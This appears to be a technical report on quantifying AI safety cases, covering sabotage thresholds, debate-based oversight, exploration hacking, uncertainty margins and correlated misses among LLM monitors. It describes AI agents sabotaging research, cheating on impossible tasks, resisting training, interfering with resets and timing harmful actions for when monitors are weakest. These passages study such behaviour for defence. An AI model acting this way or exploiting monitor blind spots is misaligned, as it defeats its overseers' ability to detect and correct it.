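The claim about outcomes requires a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as a skilled adversary could make it. They argue that sabotage would take at least *Z* bad actions, and that the agent is very unlikely to take that many before the next reset. One reason to expect a high *Z* is that a separately trained checker debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The sketch doesn't give a value for *Z*.

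### A run of 1,000 actions

In an invented example, the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and sabotage takes at least 30 bad ones, so *Z* is 30. The chance of reaching 30 depends on the error rate and on how the errors are spread over runs:

| Error rate | Average bad actions per run | Chance of 30 or more in a run |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% in every run | 10 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 2% in every run | 20 | about 2% |
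| 3% in every run | 30 | about 53% |
| 10% in one run in 100, about 0.9% in the rest | 10 | about 1% |
| 3% in exactly a third of runs, none in the rest | 10 | 33% |

The first four rows assume that errors within a run are independent. In the last row, the agent makes exactly 30 errors in each bad run.

If errors are independent, raising the error rate from 1% to 3% raises the risk from negligible to about 50%. The fourth row has the same average error rate as the first, but its risk is roughly 50,000 times as high because a run with a 10% error rate almost always passes 30 errors. At two runs a day, the company would expect a run to pass 30 errors about seven times a year in the fourth row, compared with once in several thousand years in the first.

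An average error rate is therefore not enough for a safety case. If the company accepts a one in a million chance of harm per run and errors are independent, the agent's error rate can be just under 1.1%. If the company knows only the average, it must allow for the pattern in the last row, and the limit falls to 3 errors per 100 million actions. A cap on the error rate in every run would solve the problem, since an agent with at most 1% errors in any run could never make more than 10 errors in a run. The theorem on debate doesn't provide such a cap, because its error rate is an average over questions.

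Errors could cluster because some tasks are harder than others. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. A run on an impossible task could therefore have an error rate far above the average. Learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, but the research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team raises the worse possibility that a sufficiently advanced model might choose when to fail.

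Buhl and colleagues propose calculating the expected number of bad actions from a probability distribution over the error rate. That distribution could include rare bad runs, but the expected number doesn't determine the risk. It is 10 in three rows of the table, where the risk ranges from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 3. The developer therefore needs the probability of reaching *Z*.

The calculation also assumes that errors can't add up across runs. If they could, an agent with a 1% error rate would reach 30 bad actions after about three runs, or a day and a half. Resets are meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might interfere with them. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do.

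Some harm might involve no errors at all. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) describe an AI adviser whose suggestions for experiments are all sound but never mention something the researchers have overlooked, so a count of wrong answers would be zero. They propose a training game that pushes the system to choose unpredictably among equally good answers, so that it can't favour those that serve a hidden aim. They first aim to make at most half of the outputs bad, and a commenter saw no way to get from half to nearly none.

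### The cost of errors over a long deployment

A low-stakes setting doesn't need a sharp threshold like *Z*. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead limit the system's regret, which here means how much worse things turn out than they would with a fully aligned system. The bound would be

*O*(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*),

where ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and *T* is the total number of decisions. The *O* means that the bound holds up to an unspecified constant factor.

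- **ρ*k*√*T*** is the cost of adapting. When the system meets new kinds of work, it may do badly until retraining catches up. This cost grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the cost per decision falls over time.
- **ρε′*T*** is the cost of errors that training never removes, because the debates reward them or fail to catch them. It grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decision can cost at most $1,000, retraining lags by ten decisions, ε′ is 1%, and the constant is 1. After a million decisions, adapting and the remaining errors have each cost up to $10 million. After 100 million decisions, adapting has cost up to $100 million and the remaining errors up to $1 billion. More frequent retraining would reduce only the cost of adapting, so in a long deployment the developer has to lower ε′ or limit what each decision can cost.

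The adaptation term comes from *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021), which derives it for a perfect training objective. The proof works only for convex losses, roughly those shaped like a single bowl, and the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano still expects a similar bound to hold for neural networks, but his argument is informal. Buhl and colleagues add the term for remaining errors without proving the combined bound.

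Christiano also points out that a low-stakes deployment can still be harmful. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things could get worse in many small steps. This would appear in the formula as a large ρε′*T*.

### When one action can do great harm

If a single decision could cost $1 billion, the same bound would allow losses of $20 trillion after a million decisions, which is too high to be useful. The threshold *Z* is now 1. At a 1% error rate, only about one run in 23,000 would contain no bad action. To keep the chance of a bad action to one in a million per run, the agent could average at most one error per billion actions.

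Retraining doesn't help either, because the harm comes before the correction. A system could also behave well throughout training and wait for an opportunity to cause harm once deployed. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in settings where harm comes before errors can be corrected, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be used in such settings.

Buhl and colleagues tentatively propose two approaches. The agent could generate many candidate actions and have them judged by debate before it carries any out. They expect this to help keep the error rate down but not to make the remaining errors harmless. They also hope that methods developed for training could help here too. If researchers could find the situations in which a model would misbehave, they could train it on those before release. Errors might also be less common where they matter most, if people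 judge severe cases more reliably, but Buhl and colleagues offer this only as a plausible guess.

UK AISI's agenda also suggests averaging many outputs, so that nobody relies on a single one. Suppose 11 answers are each wrong 1% of the time, independently. A majority would be wrong about once in two billion cases, which would meet the limit of one in a billion. But if all 11 come from the same model and are all wrong on the same one question in 1,000, the majority is wrong at least that often.

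It is also unclear whether research in an offline datacentre is low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues hope to use such agents for alignment research, which aims to make later AI systems safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the sketch's four contributors, argue that a mistake in this research could convince a company that an unsafe system is safe, and the company could deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. One wrong judgement about what an experiment shows could be enough, even without sabotage, so *Z* might be very small for this kind of research.

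### Exploration and human error

The sketch needs evidence that the agent explored fully in training, and Buhl and colleagues call the lack of such evidence a major gap. A model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which is known as exploration hacking. One proposed test is to hold the prover fixed and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, exploration hacking probably didn't occur.

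Nobody has turned such tests into a guarantee, and the evidence since then has mostly confirmed the problem. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning, and the models succeeded while still performing well on related tasks. Training can also fail when models aren't trying to resist it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate and found that the systems exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. The proof about equilibrium applies only to systems that reach it.

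The other large gap is human error. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to cancel out over training, so they worry about systematic ones. They say they don't know how low the rate of systematic error must be. The judge in their sketch is an AI model that imitates people, and the model could add its own errors.

Newer experiments suggest that this substitution matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases its finding on five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, using questions about scientific and technological discoveries. In results not adjusted for the judges' earlier beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. In *Confirmation bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed some older studies that had reported success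 and found that the human judges probably benefited from knowledge the models lacked. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

Debate seems to help AI judges that are good enough to follow it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer unopposed, once the judge was capable enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), adding a rebuttal let a weakened judge train a system almost as accurate as one trained with a stronger judge and no rebuttal, but both judges' verdicts became less reliable at a similar rate as training went on. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites tests of four oversight games in which success rates fell as the overseen system got stronger. A developer would therefore have to measure the judge's errors at the end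 of training, and again for each more capable model.

A debate could also be designed to withstand some human error. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes letting the prover's opponent overwrite the judge's answers on a small, fixed fraction of questions. The prover can then win only with an argument that would survive that many mistakes, wherever they occur. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The human error rate also has to stay within that fraction on the questions that come up in debates. If people are wrong on one ordinary question in 1,000, trained debaters might steer towards those questions, and the judge could then be wrong most of the time.

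A reader asked how anyone would choose the fraction when many of the questions have no known answers to check people against. The reply was that more careful human answers could give some indication. Otherwise, developers would raise the fraction until the system stopped making progress, then lower it slightly. The tolerance for human error would then depend on how useful the system remains rather than on a risk target.

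## How do the uncertainties of many components add up?

The harmful-action rate, the miss rate and most other numbers in a risk calculation are estimates. If several are a little too optimistic, a system can exceed its risk target even though no single estimate is badly wrong. Mechanical engineers have a similar problem because manufactured parts are never exactly their intended size. They use tolerance stack-up analysis to work out how far a whole assembly can differ from its design or, in reverse, how much error each part may have.

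### Stacking tolerances

Wevolver's *Tolerance Stack Up Analysis* (2026) uses the example of a housing that holds two bearings, a spacer and a retaining ring. The housing is 52.40 mm deep and the parts inside take up 52.00 mm, which leaves a gap of 0.40 mm. The tolerance is ±0.20 mm for the housing, ±0.10 mm for the spacer and ±0.05 mm for each of the other three parts. Suppose the assembly works only if the gap is between 0.05 and 0.70 mm.

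The worst-case sum adds the tolerances, as if every part were at its limit in the harmful direction:

0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.45 mm.

The gap could then be anywhere from −0.05 mm, which means the parts don't fit, to 0.85 mm, so the design fails. The root-sum-square assumes that some errors cancel:

√(0.20² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.24 mm.

This puts the gap between 0.16 and 0.64 mm, and the design passes.

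The worst-case sum assumes only that every part is within its tolerance, which a factory can check with a simple gauge. However, it requires tighter tolerances, which cost more to achieve. If 16 parts contribute equally, each may have only a sixteenth of the error permitted for the assembly, compared with a quarter under the root-sum-square. Scholz's review for Boeing, *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods* (1995), calls independence probably the most essential assumption behind the root-sum-square. The standard version also assumes that part sizes follow a bell curve centred on the intended size, with the tolerance equal to three standard deviations. About 99.73% of assemblies then fall within the calculated range.

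More assemblies fail than the root-sum-square predicts. A common correction multiplies it by 1.5, which would widen the range of the bearing gap to between 0.04 and 0.76 mm and make the design fail. Another correction allows for machines that consistently cut slightly too large or too small. These shifts don't cancel from one assembly to the next, so engineers add them directly, as in the worst case, and use the root-sum-square only for the remaining variation. If each process could be off-centre by 20% of its tolerance, the total would be 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.24, or about 0.28 mm, and the design would just pass.

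Monte Carlo simulation avoids having to choose a formula. A computer draws a random size for each part, calculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The engineer then counts how often the gap is outside its limits. With the standard bell curves, about 1 in 11,000 bearing assemblies would fail. If every size within the same tolerances were equally likely, about 1 in 110 would fail. But a simulation also depends on its assumptions. If it draws the sizes independently, it will miss any tendency for the parts' errors to vary together.

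### The law of propagation of uncertainty

Scientists use a more general version of the root-sum-square for measurements. The standard reference is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, from JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international scientific and standards bodies. Suppose a result *y* depends on inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and each input has a standard uncertainty *u*ᵢ, which is the standard deviation of the values it could plausibly have. The law of propagation of uncertainty is

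*u*(*y*)² = (the sum of *c*ᵢ²*u*ᵢ² over all inputs) + 2 × (the sum of *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ*u*ᵢ*u*ⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ over all pairs of inputs).

The sensitivity coefficient *c*ᵢ is how much the result changes per unit change in input *i*. At the invented deployment's limit, 1% of harmful actions get through and the company expects one serious harm per century, or 0.01 a year. Raising the harmful-action rate by one in a million would add 0.001 harms a year, so that rate's coefficient is 1,000. An analyst can also find a coefficient by changing one input slightly and recalculating the result.

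The second sum is the covariance term, where *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in inputs *i* and *j*, from −1 to 1. If the errors are independent, every *r* is 0 and only the root-sum-square remains. If every *r* is 1 and all the coefficients are positive, the uncertainties add linearly, as in the worst-case sum.

JCGM gives the example of ten resistors connected in series. A technician calibrates each against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms. If the standard is slightly off, all ten values are off in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm. The root-sum-square would wrongly give 0.32 ohms. Miss rates for several monitors could share an error in the same way if a developer measured them all on one unrepresentative test set. The guide's solution is to treat the common influence as a separate input. For monitors, that would mean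 estimating separately how far the test set differs from real use.

The GUM lets uncertainties be based on expert judgement as well as repeated measurement, which matters for AI because many of the inputs are judgements. But its law of propagation of uncertainty treats the result as a linear function of the inputs, which works well only if the uncertainties are small or the function is nearly linear. A supplement, ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), describes how to use Monte Carlo simulation instead.

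### Uncertain factors in a risk calculation

Estimates of AI risk are often uncertain by a factor of several, which is far too much for a straight-line approximation. If the true rate of harmful actions could be ten times the estimate, the error is +900%, and an equal error in the other direction would make the rate negative. A range from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate makes more sense.

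Logarithms turn such factors into amounts that an analyst can add. The earlier formula for expected harms per year, *N* × *h* × *s* × *g*, becomes

ln(expected harms) = ln *N* + ln *h* + ln *s* + ln *g*.

Suppose the company in the invented deployment knows the number of tasks, *N*, and that coverage and response are perfect, so that the share of harmful actions that get through, *g*, is just the miss rate. The harmful-action rate, *h*, is uncertain by a factor of 10, the chance of serious harm, *s*, by a factor of 3 and the miss rate by a factor of 2. In the worst case, the risk is 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 times the estimate. The root-sum-square on the logarithmic scale is

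√((ln 10)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 2.64,

and *e*^2.64 is about 14.

The company can use either factor as a safety margin. It still accepts one serious harm per century, but its estimated risk has to be below this by the size of the margin:

| Method | Safety margin | Estimated risk must be below | Estimated miss rate must be below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No allowance for uncertainty | 1 | one harm in 100 years | 1% |
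| Root-sum-square | 14 | one in 1,400 years | 0.07% |
| Root-sum-square with 20% shifts | 19 | one in 1,900 years | 0.05% |
| Root-sum-square with correlations of 0.5 | 31 | one in 3,100 years | 0.03% |
| Worst case | 60 | one in 6,000 years | 0.017% |

The row with shifts applies the correction for off-centre machines to the logarithms. It suits a company that suspects all its tests are somewhat too easy. The last column assumes that the company meets the stricter limit only by improving its monitor, and that the monitor's miss rate is still uncertain by a factor of 2. The required recall rises from 99% with no allowance for uncertainty to 99.93% with the root-sum-square and about 99.98% in the worst case.

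The gap between the worst-case and root-sum-square estimates widens as the number of components grows. If nine factors are each uncertain by a factor of 2, their product is uncertain by a factor of 512 in the worst case but only by a factor of 8 under root-sum-square.

How much protection a margin gives depends on what "uncertain by a factor of 10" means. The worst-case sum requires hard limits that the true values cannot exceed, but experts usually give ranges that they consider likely to contain the truth. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale, the chance that the true risk is higher than the margin allows for is as follows:

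| Meaning of the stated factors | Risk over 14 times the estimate | Risk over 60 times the estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 95% ranges | 2.5% | 0.12% |
| One standard deviation either way | 16% | 6% |

With the looser ranges in the second row, the risk would exceed the supposed worst case about 6% of the time. A safety case therefore needs to include the probability that each range contains the true value.

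The average risk is also higher than the central estimate, which the true risk is equally likely to be above or below. A risk ten times the estimate and a risk one-tenth of it are equally far from the estimate on a logarithmic scale, but the higher one adds much more to the average. In this example, the average is about 2.5 times the central estimate if the factors are 95% ranges, and 33 times if they are standard deviations. With 95% ranges, a company that only wants its average risk to meet the target could use a margin of 2.5, while a margin of 14 would make it 97.5% confident that the true risk meets the target. If the factors are standard deviations, even a margin of 14 would leave the average risk at more than twice the target.

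### Doubts about the claims in a safety case

Doubts about claims accumulate in much the same way. A 2025 study of confidence in safety cases by Barrett and colleagues applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to a small part of a case about cyber misuse. The claim was that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. It rested on three smaller claims: monitoring would detect every new attack within a day, staff would update the safety case within another five days, and the developer would take the system offline within a day after that.

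The calculation used seven probabilities. Each of the three smaller claims had one probability for how strongly the evidence supported it and another for how sound it was to rely on that kind of evidence. The seventh was the probability that the three smaller claims together establish the main one.

If *d*₁ to *d*₇ are the doubts about these elements, meaning the chance that each is wrong, the sum-of-doubts method gives

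confidence ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₇),

and the product method gives

confidence = (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × … × (1 − *d*₇).

To reach 95% confidence in the main claim, each element needs about 99.3% by either method. In an illustration with much lower confidence in the elements, however, the sum of doubts gave 0 and the product 0.2. Seven equal doubts show the same pattern:

| Doubt about each element | Sum of doubts | Product |
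|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| 5% | 65% | 70% |
| 10% | 30% | 48% |
| 20% | 0% | 21% |

The two methods differ because the sum of doubts counts a case with several wrong elements once for each of them, while the product counts it only once. Multiplying out the product gives 1 − 7*d* + 21*d*² and smaller terms, and the first two terms are the confidence given by the sum of doubts. When *d* is 0.7%, 21*d*² is only 0.1 percentage points, because two elements are rarely wrong together. When *d* is 20%, the doubts add up to 140%, which would give a negative confidence, so assessors round it up to zero.

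The sum of the doubts gives a valid lower bound on confidence however the doubts are related. Only the product requires independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume it. In their example, the same budget and staff may support all three smaller claims, so those claims could well be right or wrong together. If all seven elements were right or wrong together, a 20% doubt about each would leave 80% confidence in the main claim, compared with 21% from the product. Depending on one team doesn't make any of the claims more likely to be true, but it makes them tend to fail together.

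Reaching 99.3% for every element would be very hard, especially for claims about the future, and a full safety case has many more elements. With 100 elements, each would need about 99.95%. Adding an element with any doubt also lowers the result, even if it makes a hidden assumption explicit, so a more thorough case can score lower. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors compensate by adjusting the figures by hand, but this makes the result more subjective.

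Independent supporting arguments could help much more. The formulas above apply when every element has to hold. If either of two arguments is enough to support an element, the element lacks support only when both fail. For example, a developer might support a claim about detection with both a controlled trial and records of past incidents. If the two arguments are independent and each has 91.5% confidence, the remaining doubt is 0.085 × 0.085, or about 0.7%, which meets the required 99.3%. But if there is a 1% chance that both arguments fail for the same reason, confidence in an element cannot exceed 99%, and seven such elements give at most 93% by the product method.

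### Simulation in AI risk models

Recent quantitative models of AI risk use Monte Carlo simulation to combine uncertain estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing to espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of its several steps, because all of them must succeed.

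For a ransomware attack on smaller companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI at several levels of capability would change each factor. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those values. They revised their answers after a discussion. One round could require 50 estimates from each expert, so language models playing the role of experts supplied the estimates for the other attacks.

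Each answer becomes a probability distribution. For quantities such as the number of attackers, this is a PERT distribution, whose average is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6.

Suppose the most likely number of attackers is 20, but the distribution runs from 10 to 300. The average is then 65. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would therefore give a misleading total, so Murray and colleagues simulate the whole distributions instead.

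A Bayesian network links the estimates by making each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The AI system's score on cybersecurity tests is one input, and the chance of completing each step of an attack is conditional on success in the previous step. The simulation picks an expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, calculates the damage and repeats.

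Using one expert's estimates for all the factors in each draw keeps that expert's optimism or pessimism consistent across them. If one expert puts each of three factors at 10 and another puts each at 1, drawing all three from one randomly chosen expert gives a product of 1,000 half the time. Choosing an expert at random for each factor would give 1,000 only one time in eight, because one expert's high estimates would often be multiplied by the other's low ones.

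In nearly all the models, the range of possible damage widened as the AI became more capable. For the ransomware attack, extreme outcomes carried more weight in the human experts' estimates at higher capability levels, but not in the language models' estimates. In a few scenarios, access to AI appeared to lower a factor such as the number of attackers. This was partly because the language models gave a much narrower and less skewed range than the one for attacks without AI, which reduced the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

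Simulation doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based partly on a workshop with 22 experts. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. The test scores in the Bayesian network capture some of this connection. To capture all of it, an analyst with ten parameters would have to consider 45 pairs, and each correlation would be another uncertain estimate.

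A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. It also becomes unwieldy as variables gain more connections. For example, a variable that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations.

Analysts can revise their inputs as evidence arrives. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian statistics, which combine expert judgement with test results. For example, a developer might treat an expert's estimate of a 2% miss rate as equivalent to a test with 2 misses in 100 cases. If a real test then finds 3 misses in 400 cases, the combined estimate is 5 in 500, or 1%.

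Murray and colleagues, in their paper on methodology, concede that the difficulty of reaching high confidence in a safety case partly applies to their approach, but they believe that ranges and simulation still allow high-confidence claims. One way is to weaken the claim until nearly all simulated outcomes satisfy it. In the invented deployment, if the central estimate is one harm per century and the factors are 95% ranges, the company could be 97.5% confident that serious harm happens no more than about once in seven years. That confidence covers only errors in the inputs, because if the model leaves out a way for harm to happen, every simulated outcome leaves it out too.

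Jackson and colleagues share this concern and suggest that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Nobody can check these models against a record of AI catastrophes the way insurers check flood models against past floods. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, and a developer could act on that shared result.

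### Where the comparison with machine parts breaks down

The harmful-action rate of a new AI system has no guaranteed range, unlike the size of bearings from a factory that can measure thousands of them and throw away those outside their tolerance. The uncertainty assigned to the rate may itself be a guess. If the rate in the invented deployment were uncertain by a factor of 30 instead of 10, the root-sum-square would rise from 14 to 38. The GUM's measures of uncertainty also don't account for mistakes, such as an error in analysing the data.

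The 99.73% for machine parts means that about 27 in 10,000 assemblies will be out of range, and the factory can scrap or repair them. An AI company usually has only one deployment, with one true harmful-action rate that it doesn't know, so the 2.5% in the earlier table is the chance that the whole deployment exceeds its limit. If the true rate is ten times the estimate, it stays too high on every task until somebody notices and corrects it.

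The most serious difference is that machine parts don't adapt. Scholz considers the worst-case combination extremely rare unless someone selects the parts to produce it. A misuser can do something similar by searching for requests that a classifier misses, and a scheming agent could save its most damaging actions for when the monitor is weakest. Root-sum-square is still reasonable for independent uncertainties that nobody can exploit, but not for a quantity that an adversary can push to its limit.

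A developer can combine the two methods, much as engineers do with off-centre machines. Suppose the agent in the invented deployment can always find cases where the miss rate is twice the estimate. The company would then count that factor of 2 in full and combine only the other two factors by root-sum-square, which gives about 13. The margin becomes 2 × 13, or 26, so the estimated miss rate would have to be below about 0.04%. This margin is enough only if the agent can't find cases where the miss rate is more than twice the estimate.

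## Where do errors compound?

The calculations so far multiply rates that a developer measures separately, such as the harmful-action rate and the miss rate. The result can be far too low if the errors are connected. Two monitors may miss the same actions, someone attempting misuse may get many chances to evade one classifier, and training may encourage the behaviour that a monitor overlooks.

### Monitors that miss the same actions

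Suppose two monitors check every action in the invented deployment, and a flag from either one stops the action. Each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions (10% of 10%) get past both, which just meets the company's limit.

A shared weakness would break this calculation. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when two or more safeguards fail for the same reason. Such failures can cancel the benefit of having a backup, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include them. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, which makes all the safeguards fail at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of two monitors misses a share *q* of harmful actions, the share that both miss is

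β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

With *q* and β both at 10%, this is 1% + 0.81%, or about 1.8%. The company would then expect a serious harm every 55 years instead of every 100. To get back to 1%, each monitor could miss only about 6.5%. With a third monitor, the share missed by all three would be 1.07%, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. However many monitors the company added, the figure would never fall below β*q*, or 1%.

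The model is crude because it can't represent a cause that affects only two of three monitors. It assumes that every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide for users of reliability software, explains.

The classic evidence against assuming that errors are independent comes from ordinary software. Some critical systems run several separately written programs and compare their outputs, in the hope that the programs won't all make the same mistake. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million tests, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs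 failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if their failures were independent, and in two tests eight programs failed together.

The students had worked separately but had made some of the same mistakes. For example, a program has to consider two arrangements to recognise three points on a straight line, and more than one student forgot the same one. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that the programs did not fail independently on this particular problem, and several programs might still be more reliable than one.

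Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs written independently can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for every program. Suppose one harmful action in ten is hard to recognise, and each of two monitors misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent on any given action, both monitors miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 3.3%, of harmful actions, rather than the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

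Improving two monitors with the same test cases could make each one more reliable but also make them more alike, which might compound their errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for software debugging.

### Errors that language models share

Many AI monitors are language models, which different companies train on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend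 with a different measure.

A monitor usually only decides whether an action is harmful, so what matters is how often two monitors are wrong about the same action. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this from the two miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation ρ between the misses:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

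The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the rate at which both miss if their misses are independent, and the rest is the extra overlap. In one study, researchers had 15 models judge the same true and false claims, and used probes to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

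*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a stronger correlation between the errors of more capable models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were asked to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

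Here is what such correlations would mean for two monitors in the invented deployment:

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | One serious harm in | Miss rate each would need to meet the limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 100 years | 10% |
| 0.26 (different families, Gorbett and colleagues) | 3.3% | 30 years | 3.5% |
| 0.36 (same family, Gorbett and colleagues) | 4.2% | 24 years | 2.7% |
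| 0.56 (frontier judges, Hossain and colleagues) | 6.0% | 17 years | 1.8% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10% | 10 years | 1% |

The errors of monitors that look for sabotage might overlap more or less than those of models that judge facts or answers. Some of the measured overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If three judges are right and the key is wrong, they appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation for a group of weaker judges. But such mistakes would make up a larger share of the apparent errors of judges that are right more than 90% of the time.

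Larger panels suffer from the same problem. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, together they provide about as much independent evidence as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges.

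A majority vote can be worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, which is a reason to let a single monitor's flag trigger a check, though this would also produce more false alarms.

Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). Estimates from pairwise correlations were only 2.1% to 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. Still, a developer with several monitors should count the harmful test cases that all of them miss, since an estimate from pairs could be too low by a factor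 of two or more.

### Repeated attempts

If a misuser can make 50 attempts against a classifier with 99% recall, and each has a separate 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The result depends heavily on what happens after a detection:

| After the first detection | Chance that any attempt succeeds |
|---|---:|
| Nothing, so the person makes all 50 attempts | 39% |
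| The ban takes effect ten attempts later | 10.5% |
| The ban is immediate, but the person can open four more accounts | 4.9% |
| The person loses access at once and for good | 1% |

In the last row, anyone whose first attempt fails gets no second attempt. The risk is almost 40 times lower than in the first row, even though the classifier is no better.

The 39% figure could be too high or too low. Sending the same request 50 times will probably get the same verdict each time, so the extra attempts add little to the chance of success. But someone who learns from each refusal has a better chance with every attempt.

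AI agents can also get repeated chances to cause harm. The agent in the hypothetical deployment attempts 100 harmful actions a year, so even if the safeguards stop 99% of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. If the company withdrew the agent after the first confirmed attempt, that chance would be about 1%. The company would have to withdraw it before its next attempt, which means within four days on average. It would then have to find and correct the cause, because the same agent restarted unchanged could keep making attempts.

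### Small errors in long tasks

Repetition also matters within a single task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, and never corrects a mistake, it completes *n* steps without error with probability *p*ⁿ. The longest task it can complete with success rate *s* is therefore

*n* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*).

| Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
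|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 690 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 | 100 |

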